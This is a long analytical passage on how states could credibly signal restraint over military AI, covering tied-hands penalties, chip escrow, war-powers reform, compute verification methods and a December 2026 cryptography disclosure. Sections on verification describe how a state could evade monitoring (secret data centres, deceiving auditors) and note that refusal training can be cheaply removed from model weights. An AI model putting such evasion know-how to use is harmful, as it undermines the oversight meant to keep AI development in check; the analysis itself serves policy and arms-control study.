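Suppose the leading state tries to prevent the war by sinking a cost. A restrained state would spend at most 20, because it would lose 20 in the war. An aggressive state would spend up to 70, because peace saves it the same 20 and lets it gain 50 later. Any amount too high for the aggressive state is therefore also too high for the restrained one. Only an aggressive state would spend between 20 and 70, so a very expensive gesture should make the rival more suspicious.

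A state incurs a tied-hands penalty only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is at least 50, an aggressive state has nothing to gain from domination. Both types then make and keep the promise, so the rival can safely leave them alone.

This is a pooling outcome, so it reveals nothing about the leading state's type. A rival that thought the state was probably aggressive should still think so after hearing the promise. The rival holds back because the penalty has changed what an aggressive state would do. Its analysts would therefore learn more by studying the penalty, and whether anyone could impose it, than by studying the president's character.

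The two types can't separate in the basic game, because an aggressive state can always make the promise, avoid the war, and then keep its word if the penalty for breaking it is too high. That leaves it with 0, which is better than −20. Patell and Guest get separation only by adding a further loss for an aggressive state that leaves its advantage unused, since it may fear that its rival will catch up. This loss must be at least 20, and the penalty for breaking the promise at least 70.

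Suppose the loss is 30 and the penalty 75. An aggressive state that makes the promise ends up with −25 if it breaks it and −30 if it keeps it. War would leave it at −20, so it refuses to promise. The refusal reveals that it is aggressive, and the rival strikes. Separation therefore leads to war whenever the leading state is aggressive, whereas pooling avoids war with both types. If the aim is to prevent war, a penalty that restrains both types is better than a signal that reveals which states are aggressive.

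Pooling also requires a larger penalty when the stronger state fears that its rival will catch up. If an aggressive state would lose 10 by leaving its advantage unused, a penalty of 50 is no longer enough to restrain it, and the penalty has to reach 60.

A reducible cost can also restrain both types. The leading state hands over a deposit worth at least 50 and recovers it by keeping its promise. In Patell and Guest's version, it loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, so a deposit of 50 that fails to convince the rival raises the loss from 20 to 70. A tied-hands promise that fails to convince the rival leaves the loss at 20.

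### When leaders change

To model type shift, Patell and Guest let a restrained state turn aggressive with probability p after it has made its promise. The rival expects to lose 100 × p if it holds back and 20 if it strikes, so it holds back only if p is at most 20%. They conclude that a higher chance of change can break the pooling outcome.

That conclusion doesn't seem to follow from the game. In the pooling outcome, both restrained and aggressive states make the promise, and the penalty is already large enough to deter an aggressive state from breaking it. A restrained state that later turns aggressive faces the same penalty, so it also keeps the promise, and the rival has no reason to care how likely that change is. The derivation assumes that the rival takes the promise as proof of restraint, but a promise that both types make can't show which type a state is.

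The limit does apply where a signal works by revealing a state's type. In the separating example, only a restrained state makes the promise. If it later turns aggressive, it loses 25 by breaking the promise and 30 by keeping it, so it breaks the promise. The rival will therefore tolerate at most a 20% chance of such a change. With a penalty above 80, even a state that had turned aggressive would keep the promise.

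The limit also applies if the gain from domination can grow. A penalty of 60 restrains a government that values domination at 50, but not a successor that values it at 90. This may be closer to what Patell and Guest mean by type, which they describe as the degree to which decision-makers see something to gain. A shrinking penalty would have the same effect, which is the power-shift problem. The leading state should therefore set the penalty well above what its current leaders would gain, because it can't guarantee who will replace them.

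### How much reassurance is enough

A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leading state will get one, or that the state would use it to dominate. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make restraint much more practical. For example, if the rival puts the three chances at 50%, 60% and 50%, the chance of domination is their product, 15%. That is below the 20% threshold, so the rival holds back without any signal.

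Now suppose that new AI systems convince the rival that such an advantage is 90% likely to be possible. The chance of domination rises to 27%, and the rival strikes. If a signal had lowered the rival's estimate of the probability that the leading state is aggressive from one half to one third, the chance of domination would have been 18%, and the rival would have held back. A signal that is far from conclusive can thus prevent a war if the rival is close to its threshold for striking.

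The threshold also depends on whether a strike would work. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the programme, the rival would need to put the chance of domination above 40% before striking made sense. The practical doubts that Rendall and colleagues raise therefore reduce how much reassurance the leading state must provide. No government knows these numbers for its rival, but the arithmetic shows that the leading state can make a strike unattractive without proving that it has no plans to dominate.

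### What experiments show about reassurance

The calculation assumes that a rival will adjust its beliefs sensibly when it sees a credible signal. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested whether people do. They started from the political scientist Andrew Kydd's theory that two benign states can always win each other's trust by first cooperating on something of middling importance. If the stakes are too low, hostile states will also cooperate so they can cheat later, and if the stakes are too high, benign states won't take the risk.

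The experimenters recruited 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. In each game, a computer paired two players at random and made each one benign or hostile. Players knew their own type, but only the probability that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. They then played two rounds, choosing each time whether to cooperate. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated and 67 cents for refusing when their partner cooperated. For a hostile player, these two amounts were reversed. Anyone who cooperated alone got nothing, and if both refused, each got 33 cents. The first round had the same payoffs multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2.

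Cooperation was more informative when it was riskier. Benign players accounted for less than 60% of first-round cooperation with a multiplier of 0.2, and nearly 85% with a multiplier of 2. As Kydd predicted, pairs of benign players did best when the first-round stakes were intermediate, but they did much worse than predicted. At best, just over 40% of benign pairs cooperated in the second round, or 54% when the chance of a benign partner was two in three. When the chance was one in three, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

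Some of this caution cost the players money. At the highest level of trust and a multiplier of 0.6, benign players who cooperated in the first round could expect to earn 91 cents, against 65 cents for those who didn't. Across all conditions where cooperating was rational for benign players, 43.4% of them still refused. Those who refused also learned less from a partner's cooperation, and guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

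Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials may reason better than students. Their players also risked about a dollar rather than their country's survival. Still, the condition with the lowest first-round stakes resembles the power-shift problem, because the first round was worth much less to players than what they could gain later. If a decisive advantage would be worth far more than anything now at stake between the United States and China, a rival may learn even less from cooperation today than these players did.

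Foreign governments face a further difficulty. The players in the experiment knew what they were cooperating about, but a state can often explain away a hostile act by saying it concerns something the other side cares little about. Yoder gives the example of China's claims in the South China Sea, which might reflect national identity, a wish for natural resources, or an ambition to control shipping routes. Only some of these motives would worry the United States much. A military AI programme is similarly ambiguous, because a government can describe it as a response to a third country.

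### Who would punish a broken promise?

A tied-hands promise is credible only if someone will penalize the side that breaks it. The evidence that a leader's own citizens will do this is mixed. According to *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, two experiments found that citizens disapprove of a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it, or who breaks a commitment to peace, but an attempt to replicate one of the experiments failed.

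The same article reports a May 2024 survey of 1,515 American adults that measured the reaction abroad to military buildups by China and Japan. Each participant read about one country's buildup, and half were also told that it could count as breaking an earlier commitment to peace. Participants then rated how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4. The information about the broken commitment lowered China's score by 0.40 points and Japan's by 0.16. The share of participants likely to believe the country fell by 18 percentage points for China and 5 for Japan, though the 5-point fall was not quite statistically significant.

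The survey also measured support for the new policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government and in its citizens, all of which changed less. Only three of the eight results (four measures for each country) showed a significant fall, and none of the four measures showed a larger penalty for China than for Japan. Respondents were still willing to cooperate with a country whose word they doubted. The survey did not test whether the prospect of such a penalty makes a promise more believable in the first place.

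These results are discouraging for a state that hopes to rely on its reputation. If it broke its promise, its rivals would probably lose the most faith in it, but a rival it had just dominated could do little in response. Allies could do more, such as leaving an alliance, but they may be more forgiving. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone would be enough, though they think some penalty would remain, since even a dominant state might prefer admiration to fear.

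### Chips held abroad

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise, so the penalty for breaking the promise doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. The deposit can in principle be as large as the gain from breaking the promise, so escrow fits the game better than the other remedies. Deciding when to return the deposit is difficult. If the third party returned it on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to attack.

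Computing power may avoid this problem. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. It would never need to take them back, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But the chips would have to be worth more to the United States than domination when it was tempted to break its promise, and by then it might have plenty of better ones at home. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or choosing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. An aggressive state might also take its deposit back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the deposit at the first sign of an attack, so that the United States would have to overpower the rival and the host at the same time.

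### Giving Congress more control over war

Reforming war powers is a more familiar idea. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without prior approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and end the hostilities within 60 days. Presidents have avoided these limits. For example, the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya in 2011 didn't amount to "hostilities". A new law could require the president to consult Congress, or get its approval, before using force against a foreign state.

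The wording would matter a lot. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or would probably last, more than a week. It might therefore miss an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no troops and be over in a day. Covert action is another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice to the congressional leaders known as the Gang of Eight.

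War-powers reform does little about the power-shift problem, since Congress might be as tempted by domination as the president. It is more useful against type shift, because if an attack needed majority approval in Congress, a rival would have less reason to fear that one new president could change everything. A requirement only to consult Congress would reassure the rival much less. None of the three reform bills that Patell and Guest list, from 2014, 2021 and 2023, became law.

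### AI systems and weapons that refuse

Some measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would go further than a penalty and remove the option of domination altogether. For example, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Even if officials could easily remove such a clause, a public procedure for changing it would create some friction and make a change of policy more visible. Money spent on making models obey their specifications would be a weaker signal, because developers want obedient models anyway.

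The clause has serious weaknesses as a guarantee. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A model that would never help with an attack might still do the ordinary research that leads to a new weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits. Developers could try to make the limits permanent, but they would then lose some of their ability to correct a faulty model.

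Weapons that can't strike first, which Patell and Guest call active shields, would fire only after detecting an attack. They would have to make up most of the arsenal, or the rival would worry about the rest. They would also have to resist deception by their owner, who might fake an attack to unlock them, and by an enemy, who might hide a real one to keep them locked. A lock that disables a weapon outside a permitted area is easier to build because the weapon only has to detect its own location. The rival would still need to check that no unlocked weapons existed.

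The same technology could work in reverse, cutting power to important US military data centres if sensors detected that the United States had struck first. This would punish a broken promise without waiting for voters or allies to react. But a false alarm could disable the country's defences, and an enemy might try to cause one.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept escrow, active shields or automatic punishment today. They propose combining the more ordinary measures with regular diplomacy, which costs little but lets a rival see whether American aims are changing. This package would probably fall short of the penalty the game requires for an aggressive state. It would help when the rival is unsure and a modest change in its estimate would keep it below its threshold. Some measures could backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons programmes, for instance,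 might lead a rival to think such weapons are coming.

### Is restraint a needless concession?

Some Americans will object to reassuring an adversary at all. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a US think tank, regards China as bent on changing the international order and sees no substance in the US defence strategy's claim that a peace acceptable to both countries is possible. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States by making a terrible war less likely. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even when this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

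In the game, a restrained state gives up nothing by promising not to dominate, so any reduction in the risk of war is a gain. For a state that values domination at 50, the promise is worth making only if the chance of preventive war would otherwise be above five in seven, or about 71%. Someone who calls restraint a concession therefore either wants to keep the option of domination or thinks that war is unlikely. Evidence about China's intentions doesn't settle either position, but it does bear on the game's assumption that a rival who feels safe will leave the leading state alone. If China would try to stop the American programme even when it felt safe, a promise of restraint would not prevent that.

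Patell and Guest themselves raise another, more practical objection. Once a state can bind itself credibly, its adversaries have more reason to demand that it do so. A demand to respect sovereignty may be reasonable, but others may not be, and a government would need to decide in advance which demands to refuse.

There are also alternatives to a promise of restraint by the leading state alone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and assurance, combined with resilience, instead of threats of preventive war. If both sides made promises, neither would have to ease suspicion on its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies more on protection, and calls for the United States to make its AI infrastructure harder to disrupt and develop counters to AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets ahead. If the rival did the same, it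 would have less to fear from falling behind. In the game, reducing the rival's loss from domination from 100 to 60 would raise the risk it could tolerate from 20% to 33%, without the leading state having to promise anything.

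## Deciding what to reveal and what to keep secret

Most ways of making a promise about AI believable involve showing someone evidence. That evidence can reveal model weights, military plans, trade secrets or personal data, so the sender has to work out how much it can prove without exposing what it most needs to protect.

### When to show a capability

Some military advantages last only as long as they stay secret. A rival that learns of a new way to track submarines may build quieter ones, but the tracking can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates how secrecy prevents deterrence with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world in response to a nuclear attack but hasn't yet announced it.

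Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states in a long peacetime competition have more reason to reveal secret military capabilities than most scholars had suggested, because the political gain may outweigh the military loss. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace it, and if its rival might be unable to counter it.

Some invented numbers show how these conditions interact. A secret capability would be worth 50 to a state in a war, and revealing it would bring a political gain of 3, for instance by making the rival more cautious. The expected military loss from revealing it is 50 times the chance of war, times the chance that the rival finds a countermeasure, times the share of the advantage that the state couldn't replace.

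| Situation | Chance of war | Chance of a countermeasure | Share the state can't replace | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to counter, irreplaceable | 10% | 80% | All | 4 | Conceal |
| Hard to counter, irreplaceable | 10% | 30% | All | 1.5 | Reveal |
| Easy to counter, partly replaceable | 10% | 80% | Half | 2 | Reveal |
| Hard to counter, irreplaceable, in a crisis | 50% | 30% | All | 7.5 | Conceal |

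A secret advantage is worth more when war is near, so a crisis favours concealment in this example. But the political gain from revealing it may also be larger. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three reasons states might reveal secret capabilities during a crisis: to substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. If the gain in the last row were 8 instead of 3, the state would do better to reveal.

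A state can also reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a navy could convince others that it can hit ships from a certain distance and still hide the missile's technical details. He adds that total secrecy hurts military training, since crews can't practise realistically with a weapon that nobody may see. A ship's appearance also affects how powerful it seems. Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on the upper decks and looked formidable, while American ships kept missiles inside the hull and looked weaker, although their technology was far superior. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* treats the timing of disclosure as a further choice, and its cases include the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft.

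A rival that learns about a new AI method may copy it as well as counter it. The arithmetic above leaves out this risk, which Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*. AI models are especially easy to copy, because a thief who obtains the weights has the model itself.

Holmes's compromise is also less useful for reassurance. A state can impress a rival by demonstrating a powerful AI system while keeping its design secret, but if it wants to calm the rival, the demonstration may only cause alarm. To reassure the rival, the state has to show what the system won't do, or what the state isn't doing with it, and this usually takes more revealing evidence.

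### Choosing a channel

*Decoding Intentions* stresses the choice of channel, which affects how much a disclosure commits its sender. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* describes an example from the first Trump administration. Publicising a cyber tool makes it harder to use again, so the disclosure has a sunk cost. Most of the information about American operations against Iran and Russia came from unnamed officials who probably had permission to talk. This let the administration tell both countries that they had crossed a line and still deny the operations if it needed to.

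Officials later spoke more openly about developing ways to target Russia's leaders, hoping to deter interference in the 2020 election. This made it harder for them to back down without losing credibility. Defense One considers such declarations much more credible than sunk costs. Quek's experiments can't settle whether they are, though an open declaration clearly gives its sender more to lose. Defense One acknowledges that it can also lead to escalation.

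A government that has cancelled a military AI project could let an unnamed official tell a journalist, see how a rival reacts, and deny the story if the reaction is bad. Because the government can deny the story, the rival should give it less weight. A signed statement naming the project would be harder to disown, but it would confirm that the project had existed.

### Why evidence of good intentions exposes secrets

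Good intentions are hard to show because AI has many uses, and Brundage adds that the information needed to show them may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. A developer could reveal the most about a model by handing it over for study, but whoever received it could also use it. Brundage expects that if good evidence of intentions is lacking, more companies and armed forces will cut corners on safety for fear that less careful competitors will overtake them.

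He finds some encouragement in arms control. Adversaries have inspected each other's nuclear weapons facilities, and inspectors routinely visit chemical factories without exposing their trade secrets. AI also depends on inputs that outsiders can track, and some of the harm it could do would require equipment they can also track, such as weapons platforms or machines that make DNA.

Brundage proposes using neutral auditors, who would examine sensitive evidence and report only whether a claim was true. He thinks the growing number of independent testing organisations could do some of this work. The rival would still have to trust the auditor, so each side would probably want a say in choosing it. Legal requirements could also help, since disclosure is less commercially risky for a company if its competitors have to disclose the same information.

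He also suggests that the two sides exchange information in small steps, with each side waiting for the other to reciprocate before sharing more. This limits what an honest state loses if the other side stops. But a dishonest state can also take small steps without losing much. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, players' cooperation was least informative when little was at stake, so the early exchanges may build working habits without revealing much about either side's intentions.

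A third idea is a global system that would pay whistleblowers for reporting, for example, a secret data centre full of black-market chips, a company that deceived auditors about which model they were testing, or an army that had dropped its promise to keep a human in control of lethal decisions. Brundage's precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays for information about financial fraud. Ideally the system would rarely pay out, because potential cheats would expect to be caught and so would not cheat. He warns that a badly designed scheme could encourage people to share valuable secrets or to stage violations and then report them, and that it could put whistleblowers in great danger, especially in the armed forces.

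Finally, he proposes joint trials modelled on the US-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment, which tested whether underground nuclear explosions could be detected and involved long negotiations between scientists from both countries. He would begin with companies' AI systems and thinks armed forces may eventually test one another's. A trial can use a system that neither side minds exposing, so both can find out whether the method works before they have to rely on it for anything important.

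Brundage acknowledges that some governments will want to seem dangerous in order to deter others. Even a government that passes every inspection will remain under suspicion if it could be running another project elsewhere.

### The two claims a rival must check

Because of that suspicion, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two claims. The first is that a state's declared uses of computing power follow the agreed rules, and the second is that it has no large undeclared uses. Each claim can fail in two ways, so a rival has four things to check. The chances of detection in the table are invented.

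| What the rival checks | How a state might cheat | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work is described accurately | Give a false account of how it trained a model | 90% |
| Declared work follows the rules | Report a model openly and hope nobody notices that it lacks a required approval | 90% |
| Known data centres do no other large-scale work | Run a secret project alongside the declared ones | 70% |
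| There are no hidden data centres | Build one underground | 30% |

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be discovered, so the chance of catching it here is about 30%. Better model tests that raised the first two figures to 99% wouldn't change this. The rival would do better to spend its money looking for hidden data centres. (A state might also cheat a little in several ways at once, which this calculation ignores.)

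A government that wants to show how it trained a particular model needs to prove only that its description is accurate and that the model has the claimed properties. A promise not to build something is much harder to verify, because verification has to cover every place where the government might be building it.

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. Smaller projects may escape it, including some uses of powerful models that are already trained. The rules may also fail to serve their purpose. A rival might confirm that a model scored below an agreed limit on a test of dangerous abilities, but the test might not measure the danger that worries the rival.

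### Six ways to check

Sending an inspector to a data centre achieves little by itself. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, someone in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Baker and colleagues describe six methods that could each, in principle, check all four points.

| Method | What it can show | What it may expose | How ready it is |
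|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code, data and models the chips used | Only test results if the security holds, but possibly weights and data if it fails | Limited versions exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | Samples of internal data, and perhaps encryption keys | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
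| Physical sensors and repeat calculations | Whether declared work is reproducible and accounts for the computing done | Power use, plus code and data sent for checking | Needs new sensors, software and secure facilities |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Anything staff disclose beyond the agreed subject | Could start soon, but reliability is uncertain |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in the official account | Secrets that staff let slip | Could start soon, but staff may lie well |
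| National intelligence | Violations that the state is trying to hide | Whatever the rival's spies can find | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

The chip features rely partly on confidential computing. The two sides first agree on a test program and study its code. The owner then supplies a model and the rival supplies test questions, both encrypted. The chip runs the program, releases only the result, and adds a digital signature to show that the agreed program produced it. The owner never sees the questions, so it can't prepare the model for them, and the rival never sees the weights. Lawfare describes the general principle as checking a calculation on private data without revealing the data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted the technique with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

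An owner that relies on this type of security technology has to be confident in the chips. Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security and attach them to existing chips. Network taps record random samples of the data that chips exchange, and analysts compare these samples with what the declared work should produce. If the traffic is encrypted, the owner has to share the key, which creates a new security risk.

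Other sensors measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, which can help show how much computing a data centre is doing. A separate computer repeats randomly chosen parts of the declared work to check that the results match. If the declared work should use 70% of the data centre's capacity and the sensor readings suggest 95%, the owner needs to explain the difference. But if the readings could be wrong by five percentage points, a secret project that used 3% of capacity could go unnoticed.

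The owner may not want to send its code and models to a computer that the rival controls. Baker and colleagues propose that the rival supply and secure the machines while the owner controls the building around them. The rival can then trust the calculations, and the owner can make sure only a small, agreed amount of information leaves the building.

The three methods that rely on people work because a large AI project needs many staff. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Any of them might report a violation or contradict the official story in an interview. Staff can also expose attempts to tamper with chips or sensors, which makes the technical methods more reliable. But a state could confine a secret project to a few people it trusts and watches closely, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

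If the designers of a verification method publish how it works, both sides can test it for hidden spying tools and come to trust it, but a cheat can also study it for weaknesses. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret. They see a similar trade-off in the choice of inspector. A neutral body would have less reason to steal secrets than a rival government, but it would lack the intelligence services of a major power.

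#### What confidentiality does to a signal

These protections affect signalling because they change how much each type of state loses by accepting inspection. If confidential methods reduce that loss only for benign states, more of them will agree to inspection, and it will be just as informative. But if the privacy rules also help a hostile state hide its weapons work, inspection may no longer distinguish hostile states from benign ones. Negotiators therefore need to protect information irrelevant to the promise, such as the design of a commercial model, without protecting evidence of a breach.

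#### How soon the methods could work

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the technical methods until research had progressed substantially. The Oxford initiative's 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that with serious effort it might be possible to verify rules for data centres within a few years, and that existing hardware was enough to verify some agreements. The two assessments are compatible because both depend on work that governments and companies have not yet done.

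Researchers in China and the West have reached similar views. Dong, of Tsinghua University, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The Oxford initiative agrees that this is possible for less sensitive work on a limited scale, but says that the most sensitive calculations will need major investment in security.

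*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November (Shih, Song et al., 2026), first discusses turning broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. It then discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues consider some mechanisms more mature than others, and say that a practical arrangement acceptable to both countries will require more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. They also want both countries to trust the research itself, which is sensible because neither is likely to accept a monitoring device that the other designed alone.

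Political interest has grown faster than the technology. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A government that paid for such tools would itself send a modest signal, because the tools would make its future promises easier to check.

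### Signals that reveal a capability

A promise can reveal a secret even if nobody inspects anything. If a government suddenly issues rules for weapons developed with AI, a rival may be pleased that the government wants to control them, but may also conclude that such weapons are nearly ready.

The rival might see a 10% chance that the government is near a decisive AI weapon, and a 50% chance that it would use one to dominate others. The rival would then put the risk of domination at 5%. After seeing the new rules, it decides that the government is more restrained than it thought and lowers the second figure to 25%. But it also believes that 80% of governments close to such a weapon would write rules like these, and only 20% of other governments would. This raises its estimate that the weapon is near from 10% to about 31%. It now puts the risk of domination at nearly 8%, so the signal has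 made it more afraid even though it trusts the government's intentions more.

The government can reduce this effect by acting early and writing general rules. If its law covers all new weapons, and it reviews the law every two years whether or not anything has changed, a rival can learn little from the rules about what the government's laboratories have found. In the example, the rival would leave the first figure at 10%, and the risk of domination would fall to 2.5%. A list of sites that inspectors may not visit creates the same problem as a sudden rule, because it shows the rival where to look. Governments could agree on a standard number of exempt sites before they have anything particular to hide.

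### The cryptography statement of December 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how much to reveal about a capability that many people would find alarming. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

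On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. The same day, eight companies published Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which supported a faster move in two sentences and didn't mention the discoveries. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, disclosed more on social media, writing, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect web traffic and online banking, could be at risk.

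People learned from the urgent advice that something was wrong, but not what it was. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, describes a confusing disclosure process and increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within weeks. A separate paper by Anthropic added to the confusion by reporting theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum methods themselves, though the weaknesses were not serious enough to justify abandoning those methods.

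#### What the companies disclosed and withheld

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that the weaknesses were real and mathematical, that they had always existed, and that the two companies had found them separately. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to Anthropic's separate paper. They also announced they would move their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, with critical systems finishing sooner.

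They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also didn't identify the affected algorithms or say how badly the flaws weakened them. Johnson notes that the government hadn't provided these details either, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the flaws had broken any algorithm completely or only undermined some of the assumptions behind it.

Green and Long's two conditions help explain this mixture. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs", so other researchers might find the same flaws, which favoured telling people early. A countermeasure was also available, and the companies wanted people to use it. An intelligence agency that hoped to exploit the flaws would have preferred to keep everyone on the old systems. The public call to replace them is therefore some evidence that the US government was putting defence first, but it is weak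 because American systems needed the protection too.

Publishing the method would have helped attackers during the move. Even the limited announcement helped them somewhat, because a researcher who knows a flaw exists has more reason to look for it.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk, and it let outsiders check the results. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could confirm the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was harder to check because it only made an attack faster. In December the companies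 gave up this kind of public proof because the algorithms were in use.

#### What the faster move added

The new deadline gave outsiders evidence beyond the companies' word, and it most strongly supports their claims about the post-quantum standards. If the companies had known of a serious flaw in those standards, rushing to adopt them would have endangered their own systems. This evidence matters particularly for Anthropic, whose other paper had raised doubts about two post-quantum methods.

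The deadline is weaker evidence that the discoveries were important. Both companies already planned to make the change, so only the extra cost of hurrying counts as a signal. If the change would cost 100 at any time and hurrying adds 20 (again, invented figures), outsiders should judge the signal by the 20. The companies also had other reasons to hurry, including the NSA's call and the prospect of quantum computers. It is probably better evidence that two competitors reported similar discoveries and that the government acted on them.

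The deadline is ambiguous evidence for the claim that the public faced no immediate threat. The companies probably would not have given themselves until mid-2027 if they had expected an attack within weeks, but they would not have brought the date forward by years without seeing some danger. They also had a reason to sound calm, since they were arguing against restrictions on cryptographic research by American AI developers. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

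On 5 December the faster move was still a promise, and most of its cost was still to come. Outsiders will be able to check part of the move, because anyone who connects to a public website can see which encryption it offers. They can't see the companies' internal systems, where the weights of unreleased models are likely to be, so an independent auditor would have to check those.

The companies could have prevented some of the alarm by saying on 2 December that the post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the discoveries were unrelated to Anthropic's paper. Those facts would have given attackers very little help. Instead, people spent three days interpreting an urgent government warning, a two-sentence company statement and an executive's hints on social media.

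## Binding oneself without losing control of military AI

A commitment convinces a rival because it removes options, but the government that made it may later need those options. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new as one obstacle to agreements on AI.

Suppose a government promises that a person will approve every strike by its AI-guided weapons. In invented numbers, skipping the approval would gain it 10 on an ordinary day, because its forces could act faster, and 60 in an emergency with its communications jammed. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 40, the government will keep its word on ordinary days and break it in the emergency, so a rival that mainly worries about emergencies learns little from the promise. A penalty of 70 would deter it in the emergency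 too, but the government would then have to give up the 60 when it needed it most, and it may prefer to promise nothing.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A government may want to give up control, for reasons Schelling explained in his 1960s work on nuclear brinkmanship. A rival with nuclear weapons may not believe a leader's threat to use his own, because doing so would invite the destruction of his country. Schelling's answer was a threat that leaves something to chance, in which the leader takes steps that make a disaster more likely without having to choose it.

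Schelling's example was two mountain climbers on one rope. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But if one moves closer to the edge, the risk of a fall rises for both, and the other may give in to end the danger. He also used the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, which leaves the decision to the other driver.

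States have used milder ways of binding themselves than automation. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, which raised the risk that someone less cautious than the president would use it. But a person still had to decide to launch. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) argues that an automated launch system would bind a leader more tightly, because it would fire when its conditions were met even if firing had become irrational.

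The Soviet Union came close to building an automatic nuclear retaliation system. Its Dead Hand system, also known as Perimeter, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

A threat to automate retaliation carries a real risk of a mistaken launch. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear strike that wasn't happening. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack to his superiors. Under full automation, nobody would be in a position to make that judgment.

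### Testing automated threats

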